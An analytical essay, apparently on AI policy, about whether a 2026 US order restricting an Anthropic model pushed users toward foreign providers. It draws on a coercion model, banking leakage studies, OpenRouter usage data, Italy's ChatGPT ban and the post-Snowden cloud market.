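Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a country's banks earn 100 with the global system. If they had used only the home system from the start, it would be well developed and they would earn 60. Because they have used the global one instead, the home system is less developed, and without global access they would earn only 50. The dominant country then demands 50, which leaves the banks with 50, 10 less than if they had never joined. Their government expects this, so it subsidises the home system and bars its banks from the global one. Every government does the same,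 and the global system loses all its foreign users.

Clayton and colleagues show that everyone is then worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others. Even the dominant country loses, because it has nobody left to extract anything from. If it makes a binding promise to take only 10 of the 100, the banks keep 90, joining is worth it again, and the dominant country gets 10 instead of nothing. This works as long as the share it takes is small enough. They think this is part of why powerful countries set up bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules also bind the countries that wrote them.

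In theory, then, a dominant supplier can gain by limiting its own power to cut buyers off. For AI, that limit might be a statute that defines when the Commerce Department may withdraw a model and who can overrule the department. Lutnick did the opposite when he kept the right to reimpose the controls. A policy document that the same officials could drop next month would not be enough, because foreign governments have to believe the promise before they act on it.

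There are three reasons for caution in applying this to the June order. Washington did not ask India or TCS for anything, so there was no extraction. A foreign government that thinks the order was about safety has less to fear than the model implies. Finally, the complete break depends on the simplest version of the model, in which the dominant country takes everything. Clayton and colleagues call that result stark and expect only a tendency in the same direction under more realistic assumptions.

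The other caution is that in the model, governments force the decoupling. Each bank is too small to affect the home system's quality, so on its own it would keep using the global one. If that is right, the main response to June should come from ministries that fund national models and write procurement rules, and private firms may do little more than buy a backup.

Clayton and colleagues also found that a country can protect itself quite cheaply, because a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Suppose a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts its relative sales by 3%. By the standard formula for this kind of model, the cost of the input rises about 4.5-fold if a supplier with 95% of the market cuts the country off, and about 2.6-fold if the supplier has 85%. A modest alternative therefore removes a good part of the threat, for the same reason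 that the $180 backup was worth buying in Toronto. A country can become much harder to coerce while still buying most of its AI from the United States.

### Adding up all the buyers

What matters for safety is the total effect across buyers, including those the restriction never touched. A short formula keeps track of it.

Let D be the amount of use that the government restricts. Measure harm so that one unit of use at an ordinary American provider causes one unit of expected harm. After the restriction, a share s of that use moves to a foreign provider that is r times as risky, and a share t moves to other American providers that are as risky as the original. The rest stops. Harm was D before and is now D × s × r plus D × t, so the change is:

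D(sr + t − 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction cuts off 100 units of AI use, each of which causes one unit of harm. Buyers move 20 units to foreign providers, where each unit causes twice as much harm, and 50 to other American providers, where the harm per unit is unchanged. The remaining 30 units stop. Total harm falls from 100 to 90, so the restriction reduces harm even though 70% of the use leaks to other providers.

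The order can also affect bystanders, the buyers whose models the government did not restrict. If their total use is B and a share q of it moves to the riskier foreign provider as a precaution, harm rises by Bq(r − 1), because each unit that moves causes r units of harm instead of one. With B = 1,000 and q = 0.02, 20 units move and harm rises by 20. With the bystanders included, the order raises total harm by 10 instead of reducing it.

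In this example, only 2% of bystanders' use moved, but that outweighed the order's benefit because their total use was so much larger than use of the restricted models. The order would have broken even if 1% had moved. Bystanders' use was also much larger in June, when the restricted models were three days old and the bystanders included everyone abroad who used any other American model.

Second-sourcing, which looked harmless for the Toronto firm, can bring q to that 1% even if no customers leave. This happens if a tenth of bystanders add a foreign backup and send it a tenth of their work to keep the connection tested.

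Unpredictability affects the result mainly through q. If the government publishes clear criteria, most bystanders can see that the rule will not reach them and have no reason to move. Suppose this lowers q to 0.5%. The bystanders then add 5 instead of 20, and the total change is −5, so the order now reduces harm while restricting as much as before.

The other crucial number is r. If the foreign provider is as careful as the American ones, r is 1, so bystanders who move add no harm and the restriction cannot backfire. With the other numbers as above, the order does net harm only if r exceeds 1.75. If no bystanders moved, that threshold would be 2.5.

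### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the restricted model is no riskier than other American models, but governments usually restrict a model because they think it is. Let k be the riskiness of the restricted model relative to an ordinary American one, so that the first part becomes D(sr + t − k). With k = 3, the example gives a fall of 210 from the restricted users and a rise of 20 from the bystanders, for a net fall of 190. The break-even point is k = 1.1, so even with the bystanders moving, the order reduces total risk if the restricted model is more than 10% riskier than the rest.

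In effect, the government and Anthropic disagreed about k in June. It was large if officials were right about the bypass, and near 1 or even below it if Anthropic was right. If k were 0.5, the order in the example would do harm even without counting the bystanders, because it would move people from a safer model to a less safe one.

The formula also wrongly assumes that all use is equally harmful. Suppose that attackers account for 1 of the 100 restricted units but for 90 of the 100 units of harm. If they all move to the foreign provider, their harm doubles to 180, and the order nearly doubles the total. If they cannot find a good enough model and give up, total harm falls by about 90%. The other 99 units have little effect on the total in either case. For the most dangerous uses, then, the effect of the order depends mainly on whether a comparable model exists abroad.

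The length of an order also matters. If the numbers in the example are yearly rates, an 18-day order reduces harm among the restricted users by 10 × 18/365, or about 0.5. Bystanders who invest in switching to a foreign model and stay there for a year add 20. By this estimate, short, alarming orders prevent little harm relative to the harm they cause, although a yearly average would understate the benefit of an order that stopped an imminent attack in those 18 days.

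The formula ignores any improvement in the restricted model, which would count in the order's favour. If Anthropic's new classifier makes Fable 5 safer for as long as it is on sale, the benefit will outlast the order. Other developers may also have tightened their safeguards to avoid receiving a similar letter. But the formula counts only harm, so it also leaves out a point against the order, which is that the 30 units of use that stopped were presumably benefiting someone.

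### Measured leakage in banking

When a regulator makes lending more expensive for the banks it controls, borrowers can go to banks it doesn't control. Economists have measured this leakage by counting the loans.

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studies British banking between 1998 and 2007, when the Financial Services Authority, unusually, set a separate capital requirement for each bank. This requirement, the minimum amount of its own funds that a bank must hold against its loans, ranged from 8% to 23%. The regulator told each bank its figure in a formal letter to the board and did not publish it. The rules applied to 104 British banks and British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to the 173 British branches of other foreign banks, which answered to their home regulators.

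Such a study could mislead if regulators raised requirements at banks whose loans were going bad, because those banks would be cutting back anyway. Aiyar and colleagues found little sign of this. The regulator based its decisions mostly on a bank's organisation and systems, and changes in loan losses did not predict changes in the requirement.

When the regulator raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the bank's lending growth fell by between 5.7 and 8 percentage points. For every 1% that tighter rules took off the regulated banks' lending, the unregulated branches increased theirs by about 3%. There were more branches than regulated banks, but the average branch lent only £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank. Allowing for both differences, Aiyar and colleagues estimate that the branches replaced 32.9% of the lost lending. They consider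 this leakage figure a likely lower bound, since borrowers could also have gone to lenders outside Britain or sold bonds.

They also checked whether regulated banks picked up each other's lost customers and found no significant response. In the formula, s was about a third and t was about zero. With those values and no bystanders, a restriction backfires only if the substitutes are more than three times as risky. The branches' home regulators typically required 8% capital, against an average of about 11% for the banks under British rules. That difference does not suggest loans three times as risky, so the tightening probably did reduce risk.

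A third is a useful starting point for estimating leakage in AI, though there are reasons to expect a different figure. Leakage could be higher because anyone can download an open-weight model from anywhere, whereas lending depends on local knowledge of the borrower, which is why branches already in Britain were the main substitute. It could be lower because a foreign model may be no substitute at all for the hardest tasks, whereas a pound from a foreign branch is as good as a pound from Barclays. The British study also does not measure the effect on bystanders, because it covers how lenders filled a gap and not whether customers of unaffected banks became alarmed.

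Lending can also become riskier when it moves abroad. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the cat's away the mice will play*, studied how banks lend abroad, using data on 155 banks and 9,613 firms they lent to in 16 countries. Most of these countries are in central and eastern Europe, where western banks own much of the banking industry.

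The study compared towns within the same country. One Czech town might have mostly branches of KBC, whose parent answers to Belgian regulators, and another mostly branches of Erste, whose parent answers to Austrian ones. Czech rules and the Czech economy are the same in both towns, so if lending differs, the parent's home rules may be the reason. To gauge how risky the lending was, the study measured how often banks turned away firms without audited accounts, because those firms are harder to assess.

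An earlier version, *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2011), gives the size of the effect. It compares towns whose banks faced strict limits at home on side businesses such as insurance and property with towns whose banks faced loose ones. Unaudited firms in towns whose banks faced strict limits were 6.9% less likely to have a loan refused, while there was no difference for audited firms. Banks that could not take certain risks at home seem to have looked for others abroad, although the paper does not establish the mechanism. *Does Regulation at Home Affect Bank Risk-Taking Abroad?* (Popov, 2012), an article for the European Central Bank, concludes that curbing risk in one market "may simply push banks to reallocate risk abroad".

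Not every strict rule had this effect. When home rules shielded banks from competition, the banks were more cautious abroad and no more likely to lend to unaudited firms. Higher capital requirements loosened lending abroad less, and mainly when the home supervisor was weak. Weak supervision at home also strengthened the other effects. Ongena and colleagues suggest that the harmful rules all reduced banks' profits at home, which gave them a reason to seek riskier business elsewhere.

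## What users of AI models did in 2026

Nobody has a count of AI model use comparable to the loan data that let economists measure leakage in British banking. The closest data come from OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models through a single API and publishes how much text each one processes. Most headlines about users abandoning American AI are based on OpenRouter's token shares, meaning the portion of the platform's text that each model processes.

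Chinese open-source models handled about 1% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and an average of 13% in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025). By November 2026 they dominated the platform. The table shows traffic, in trillions of tokens, in three weeks of autumn 2026.

| Week | Whole platform | Chinese models counted | US models counted | Models not counted |
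|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 44.0 |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 66.3 |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 79.6 |

Yicai Global reported the September figures in *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the November figures in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The October figures come from Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

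The November count covers only the nine most-used models, and the gaps in the other two weeks suggest that those counts used the same method. The popular comparison of 111 trillion Chinese tokens with 19 trillion American ones therefore leaves out more than a third of the traffic. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) puts Chinese models at over 60% of all OpenRouter traffic and American models at about 30%, down from roughly 70% for American models a year earlier. The shift is still large, but on these figures Chinese models have about twice the traffic of American ones, rather than the six times implied by the popular comparison.

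American models' share also fell, although their volume did not. In the week ending 24 November 2025, OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens in total. A year later, three American models alone processed more than two and a half times that. Most of the growth in the use of Chinese models must therefore be work that was not going through OpenRouter in 2025, although some of it may have come from firms that used to buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

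OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. Its data excludes traffic through model developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and companies' own machines. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* puts OpenRouter's traffic in early 2026 at about three trillion tokens a day, against 140 trillion in China. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that OpenRouter's users skew towards independent developers, who pay their own bills and can change models easily. The data omits both a bank with an Anthropic contract and a firm running GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it could understate the use of either American or Chinese models.

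### A rise that began in February

CNBC and Bloomberg have used OpenRouter's data to report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the first half of 2025, US companies sent 4.5% of their tokens on the platform to Chinese models. The share has been above 30% in every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of CNBC's report of early July.

Lutnick sent his letter four months after 8 February, so the June order cannot have started this rise. Chinese models also took the lead across the platform as a whole before the order. SUFE reports that they first overtook American models in early March, and Yicai Global counts 30 consecutive weeks in the lead, starting with the week of 27 April. Gordon reports that the four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week of the order.

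The order could still have sped up the rise, and some July figures seem to fit that. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports Bloomberg's finding that Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens had reached about 60%, with 63% in the first week of July. A July article in Fortune (2026) gives 57% for one week that month. Compared with CNBC's peak of 46%, these figures look like a jump of more than ten points within weeks of the shutdown.

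But CNBC published its 46% peak on about 7 July, when Bloomberg's figure was supposedly 63%. Fortune's August commentary describes 58% in mid-July as a record, which is impossible if the share was 63% two weeks earlier. The news organisations probably counted different things, for example by defining a US company differently. The jump may be real, but the difference between CNBC's and Bloomberg's figures does not show how large it was.

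These companies are also American. They lost Fable 5 for 19 days like everyone else, but the order was about foreign nationals, so a firm in Ohio with an all-American staff had less reason than TCS to fear another such order.

### How much of this is price

Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, told CNBC that open-source Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Sinolytics, a million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.28, about 99% less than the $25 charged for Claude Opus 4.8.

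The price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro also fell around the time of the order. It was $3.48 per million output tokens in Gordon's article of 16 June and about $0.87, or 75% less, in Fortune's of late July. Meanwhile, many American labs were raising the price of their most advanced models, according to an excerpt of a CNBC report in Human Progress. The price cut could have produced DeepSeek's growth in July without the order, so that growth alone doesn't show that the order had an effect.

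Low prices also distort token share. Suppose a firm spends $1,000 on output from Claude Opus 4.8 and $100 on output from DeepSeek V4 Flash. It gets 40 million tokens from Claude and 357 million from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's token share is 90%, but 91% of the firm's money goes to Anthropic.

CodeSOTA (2026) multiplied each developer's tokens by its average price and estimated that in April, Anthropic accounted for 12.3% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading models but 45.8% of the spending. Software implementation was the largest category of spending on OpenRouter in November. Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22% of that spending and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro for 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by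 about 60% as Chinese models grew to more than half of the platform's use.

Chinese models reached a 61% market share on OpenRouter in February, but Gülen (2026) notes in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that free giveaways were inflating the token volume.

Company spending outside OpenRouter shows a much smaller shift. Ramp, which handles corporate spending for American businesses, publishes an index of what its customers pay for AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of Ramp customers that buy AI paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms are the usual way to rent open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In July, the share of businesses paying Anthropic also rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's share rose slightly to 39.7%. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's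 lead economist, wrote that the growth of open-source models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

In the first month after the government lifted the order, Anthropic gained more business customers on Ramp than any rival. But Ramp's customers are mostly American, so its index might not show a large loss of customers in countries such as Germany or India at all.

Anthropic's revenue includes sales to foreign customers. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which began on the day access to Fable 5 started to return, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That was about 47% more than in the second quarter, though growth had been about 144% the quarter before. A mass departure of customers seems unlikely given these figures, but a company growing this fast could have lost thousands of foreign customers, or failed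 to win them, without any visible drop in total revenue.

### Looking for a break at 12 June

If unpredictability drove people away, their use of other providers should have risen in the days after the order by more than the existing trend would predict. The best candidate for such a jump is GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released within days of the order. The company advertised it by criticizing frontier models that "can suddenly become unavailable". Zhipu's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday.

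Harpreet Arora of Vercel, which hosts web applications and the AI models behind them, told CNBC that GLM-5.2 had spread faster than any other model the company tracked in 2026. In the model's first full week, its daily tokens on Vercel grew about 27-fold and its number of customers about 80-fold.

Multiples like these are easy to reach when launch-day usage is almost zero. Customers also grew three times as fast as tokens, so by the end of the week the average customer was using only about a third as much. That looks more like many people trying a new model than firms moving their work to it. GLM-5.2 was also good and cheap, at $4.40 per million output tokens, so it would probably have attracted many users in any week.

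The five most-used models on OpenRouter in July came from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Moonshot. None came from Z.ai, which had most openly marketed its model as an answer to the shutdown.

Use of Chinese models did not fall back when access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as a temporary rush caused by the shutdown should have. Lasting fear would explain this, but so would a continuing rise unrelated to the order. Moonshot also released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and estimates in a July Fortune article (2026) show Kimi downloads tripling in the following week to more than 930,000. Companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before the release, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

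Tracking the same people before, during and after the shutdown gives better evidence. Hua (2026) did this in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* with 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its three days on sale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can credit the model it used in each pull request (a proposed change to a software project). Hua collected these credits from GitHub, where many developers publish their code.

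While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the group's pull requests that credited Claude named it. During the shutdown, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still on sale. In the formula for total harm, users who switched to Opus 4.8 count toward t, the share that moves to other American models. Their switch did not change the risk if Opus 4.8 was about as safe as Fable 5.

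Hua could not see tools other than Claude, so a developer who moved to GLM-5.2 would have dropped out of the count. As a partial check, the share of all the group's pull requests that credited Claude was 6.7% before Fable 5 came out, 16.5% while it was on sale, 6.7% during the shutdown, and 8.1% afterwards. The group seems to have gone back to its old habits, although developers don't always credit the tool they use and Hua could not identify the tool behind the other 93% of pull requests during the shutdown.

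Losing the model did not seem to hurt these developers' work much either. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day each during the shutdown, up from 4.8 before Fable 5's release. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, and estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Almost all the developers accepted their own changes, so the acceptance rate is a weak test of quality, but the results suggest they had little need to look abroad for a replacement.

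The study's finding that looks most like a lasting effect is that only 26.9% of the group's credited pull requests named Fable 5 after 1 July. Dixit's theory would predict some reluctance to return. But the developers mostly stayed with Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model that Commerce could have restricted just as easily, so they were hardly avoiding US regulation. Many may have decided that the older model was good enough for the price. Businesses on Ramp seem to have agreed, since Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic.

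### Replacing a provider or adding one

The Chinese share of tokens rises when a firm sends a tenth of its work to Kimi, and also when a firm cancels its Claude account. Reporters have found far more firms that moved part of their work than firms that cancelled.

Lindy's move from Anthropic to DeepSeek is the clearest case of full replacement. Its Anthropic bill had become the start-up's largest expense, exceeding the payroll for more than two dozen employees. "It was just 10x cheaper," its founder, Flo Crivello, said in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Lindy announced the move in the same month as the order, so someone looking only at dates could easily mistake a price decision for a political one.

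Other firms moved only part of their work. DoorDash uses Kimi for "lower-level work" in programming, and its technology chief, Andy Fang, cites better quality as well as lower cost. Airbnb told CNBC that it mainly runs on American models and makes limited use of Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to a model it built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The legal technology company Harvey used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and has now built one on Kimi K3. Harvey says the new model beats Fable 5 at complex legal work.

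Thomson Reuters is the most relevant of these to the claim, because it has its headquarters in Toronto and the June order covered its Canadian staff. Its technology chief, Joel Hron, explained the move by saying that companies can get useful results without ever larger and more expensive models. Fear could still have been a second motive, since executives may not volunteer that they distrust a government whose contracts they want. But the evidence for fear in June came mainly from analysts' predictions. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, for example, told Gordon that the order would "push scale" for Chinese open-source models. Use did grow afterwards, but price alone could explain that.

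Many American firms that use Chinese models rent them from American hosts. They do this to keep their data in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), and Airbnb uses only US-based providers to run Chinese models. These firms are probably not trying to avoid US regulation, since Washington can regulate the hosts as easily as it regulates Anthropic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the administration could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology.

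Surveys give only limited evidence of users' motives. In the CUDO Compute poll, a minority of respondents put cost and performance above sovereignty. But the poll was taken before the order, so it cannot show what the order changed, and answers to a general question about sovereignty are a poor guide to what a firm does when it has to pay.

### Developers who were never going to buy Fable 5

Price alone can decide which model a developer in Nairobi or Dhaka uses, before trust is considered. Generating 20 million output tokens a month would cost $1,000 with Fable 5, $500 with Opus 4.8, $88 with GLM-5.2 and $5.60 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. A developer earning $600 a month could easily afford only DeepSeek V4 Flash, and could not realistically afford Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Gordon reports that Chinese open-source models are popular in many developing countries because they balance price and performance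 well.

Other users cannot buy American models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, including Hong Kong, and ChatGPT was also unavailable in Russia and Iran in 2024. These barriers are strict but old and well known, which makes them nearly the opposite of what happened in June.

Such users may account for a good part of the Chinese share on OpenRouter, since SUFE notes that many users of Chinese models there are developers outside China. They matter a lot for how widely safety standards spread. But they never had an American model to lose, so their choice of a Chinese one is not evidence that unpredictable regulation drives people away. The order could affect them later, when their businesses grow and they can afford to choose. They would then have to weigh the cost of switching from Qwen or DeepSeek, as well as what happened in June.

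### Italy's ChatGPT ban

An earlier shutdown gives some idea of how quickly users react. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority suddenly blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the ban at the end of the month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares the change in activity among 1,786 Italian developers on GitHub after the ban with the change among 6,407 developers in Austria and France over the same days (a difference-in-differences design). Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, with no significant effect after that. Broader measures of activity did not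 change significantly even in the first two days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at how Italians got around the ban, using data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without it. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's relative scale. For the week, they averaged about 21 points above it. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9%.

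The next version of the paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), no longer found that output halved. It expanded the sample to more than 36,000 developers, added Spain and used wider measures of output, and found no significant overall effect. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban and found an 8.7% drop in productivity in the first week. The three analyses disagree, so the effect on output remains unclear. The evidence that circumvention rose is stronger, since the 2024 version found it too.

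Italians turned to VPNs because OpenAI was still running ChatGPT everywhere else. When Anthropic switched its models off worldwide in June, VPNs were useless and people had to use a different model. The Italian case therefore shows that many users will work around a ban within a day or two, but it does not show that they will change provider. Italians may not have had much choice of provider. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rivals such as Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that no comparable general-purpose model was accessible.

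### The comparison that would test the claim

A proper test would compare foreign users with American users, as the Italian studies compared Italians with Austrians and French. Anthropic cut off both groups on 12 June, and both saw the same price cuts and the launch of GLM-5.2. The order targeted only the foreign users, so they had more reason to expect another one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign firms increased the share of their AI spending that went to non-American providers from 30% in May to 42% in September, while American firms increased theirs from 20% to 29%. At most three points of the foreign firms' 12-point increase would then be a response to how American rules treat foreign firms, because the American firms' share rose by nine points too.

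The comparison could be biased in either direction. Some American firms have foreign staff and may also have been alarmed, which would make the effect look too small. Foreign users in poorer countries respond more to price, which would make the effect look too large when DeepSeek cuts its prices, so the test should compare firms of similar size and income. It should also measure both spending and tokens, separate firms that dropped a provider from those that added one, and look at new projects, where Dixit's theory predicts the largest response.

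As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Hua's study comes closest, but it does not separate American developers from foreign ones. OpenRouter could probably make the comparison from its own records, since Aubakirova's *State of AI*, the company's study of 100 trillion tokens, already breaks down use by region and examines how long users stay with a model. Anthropic could also make it, and would learn how many of its foreign customers came back in July.

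## What cloud customers said and did after losing trust

Cloud computing went through a similar scare in 2013, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out. That June, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes, including PRISM, which collected customers' data from American internet companies. A firm in Munich that rented storage and computing power from Amazon or Microsoft now had to wonder whether a foreign government was reading its files, and it had no way to find out.

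### The forecasts

Two months later, Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that American cloud providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. Castro worked for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. He assumed that even without Snowden's leaks, rivals would cut the American share of the foreign market from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016. His low estimate of losses assumed a 2016 share of 65%, and his high estimate assumed 55%. He expected the foreign market to be worth $113.9 billion in 2016, so every ten points of lost share would cost American firms $11.4 billion that year.

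Castro based those ten and twenty points on a survey. The Cloud Security Alliance (2013), an industry body, polled its members in the weeks after the first leaks and got almost 500 responses. Of the 207 respondents outside the United States whose answers SC Media reports, 56% said their company would be less likely to use an American provider, 31% said the leaks had not affected their plans, and 10%, or about 21 people, said their company had already cancelled a project. Castro admitted the data were thin, but he still treated these cancellations, whose size is unknown, as a sign that American firms could lose a tenth of a $114 billion market.

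*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the market research firm Forrester, put the possible loss at $180 billion. That figure assumed that buyers worried more about spying than they valued the cloud, but nobody knew whether they did.

The survey with the most alarming headline was *NSA After-shocks* (2014), published by NTT Communications, which stood to gain from it. The pollster Vanson Bourne questioned 1,000 IT managers in February and March 2014 (300 in the United States, 200 each in Britain, France and Germany, and 100 in Hong Kong). Of the 1,000, 88% said they were changing how they bought cloud services, and 31% said they were moving data to places they knew to be safe. NTT had more than 150 data centres around the world and sold customers a choice of where to store their data. The paper ends by advising buyers to look for that choice.

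NTT's detailed results are less dramatic. Among the European managers, 97% said they would be most comfortable buying from a European provider, but only about one in five of all respondents would refuse to buy from a foreign one. Among both the Americans and the Germans, 19% said they were delaying or cancelling cloud projects, compared with 6% of the British. Americans using American suppliers had no foreign government to worry about, so these answers probably reflect general nervousness about the cloud as much as any wish to leave American suppliers.

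### What customers did

The earliest evidence of what customers did came from Netcraft, a British firm that tracks where websites are hosted. Data Center Knowledge reports that in 2013, 40 of the 10,000 most popular sites left American hosting companies and 47 moved to them. Across Netcraft's whole survey, 3.6 million sites left the United States and 3.9 million arrived. Nearly 1.2 million of the arrivals came from Germany, whose interior minister had just told people who feared interception to avoid American servers. However, public websites hold little confidential data, so these figures are weak evidence of what banks did with their records.

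In a Forrester survey from the summer of 2014, 26% of 1,668 decision-makers outside the United States said their company had stopped or reduced its spending on American internet services over security concerns in the past year, according to SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015). About a third of that group cited fear of intelligence agencies, which gives the 9% in the headline. Others wanted to support domestic businesses or had to follow rules on where they stored data. The headline's "dump" is too strong, because the question also covered firms that had only cut back.

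The table separates attitudes and plans from what respondents said they were doing or had done. It includes an opt-in poll of TechWeekEurope readers.

| Survey | Respondents | Attitudes and plans | Reported action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2013 | 207 outside the US | 56% less likely to use a US provider | 10% had cancelled a project |
| TechWeekEurope, 2013 | 800 readers | 58.7% planned to leave US providers | – |
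| NTT Communications, 2014 | 1,000 in five countries | 97% of Europeans most comfortable with a European provider | 16% were delaying or cancelling projects |
| Forrester's survey, 2014 | 1,668 outside the US | 53% would not trust a US cloud with critical data | 26% had cut spending, about 9% because of spying |

Even the last column contains only survey answers. Forrester used its answers to estimate the losses in dollars, and *PRISM’s Business Impact* concluded that Forrester's first forecast had been far too high. The new estimate was $47 billion over three years, mostly lost by traditional outsourcers, the companies that run other firms' IT departments. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million of it, according to Henderson (2015), *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers Not as Bad*. That is about a fortieth of Castro's low estimate, but it was still partly a forecast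 because the three years ran to the end of 2016.

ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015) argued that the damage from U.S. surveillance would "likely far exceed" $35 billion because it had spread beyond the cloud to the whole technology industry. ITIF wanted Congress to reform surveillance, which gave it a reason to stress the losses, and it supported the claim mainly with examples. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* reports that the German government said it would end its contract with Verizon, and that a web-hosting company called Servint had lost more than half its overseas clients. Microsoft lost the Brazilian government as a customer, according to Transcend Media Service's *Revelations of N.S.A. Spying Cost U.S. Tech Companies* (2014). These examples don't show how many customers stayed. Two of the three cases involve governments,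 which is roughly what Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion would predict.

Market share figures cover the whole market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts European providers' share of their home market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with little change since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70% between them. The European market grew sixfold between 2017 and 2024, to €61 billion. European providers' revenue therefore rose from roughly €3 billion to €9 billion, while other providers' revenue rose from about €7 billion to €52 billion. A European provider could truthfully report record business even though European providers' combined share had fallen by about half.

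Synergy's figures start four years after Snowden's disclosures, so they could miss an early dip in American providers' share. In 2017 non-European firms had 71% of the European market. That is slightly below the 75% that Castro expected American firms to have abroad without a scandal, and well above the 55% to 65% he expected with one. The two measures cover different regions, and not every non-European firm is American, so American providers may have lost a few points of market share in Europe in those first years because of the disclosures. If so, they had more than recovered by 2022.

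Nobody appears to have published an econometric study of the sales that American cloud firms lost. The closest is a study of share prices, *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches* (Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues, 2015). It covers 27 news reports that tied a listed company to NSA surveillance, and compares each company's share price with the price predicted from movements in the wider market. On the day of the news, the shares did 0.27% worse than predicted on average, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Sinanaj and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the revelations hurt investors' confidence. Investors clearly did not expect customers to leave en masse, but 0.27% of a company worth $300 billion is about $800 million, so the study cannot rule out losses as large as Forrester's estimate for the cloud.

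### Why most of them stayed

Moving a company's systems out of a cloud is slow and expensive. Engineers have to copy the databases, rewrite any software that relies on the old provider's own services, and usually run both systems side by side until the new one works. A manager can sincerely tell a pollster that the firm is less likely to use an American provider, then find that leaving would take two years.

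Customers also had no comparable provider outside the United States to switch to. Leviathan Security, a consultancy, looked for clouds where anyone could open an account and rent computers without negotiating a contract. It found seven, all American: Amazon, DigitalOcean, Google, HP, Linode, Microsoft and Rackspace.

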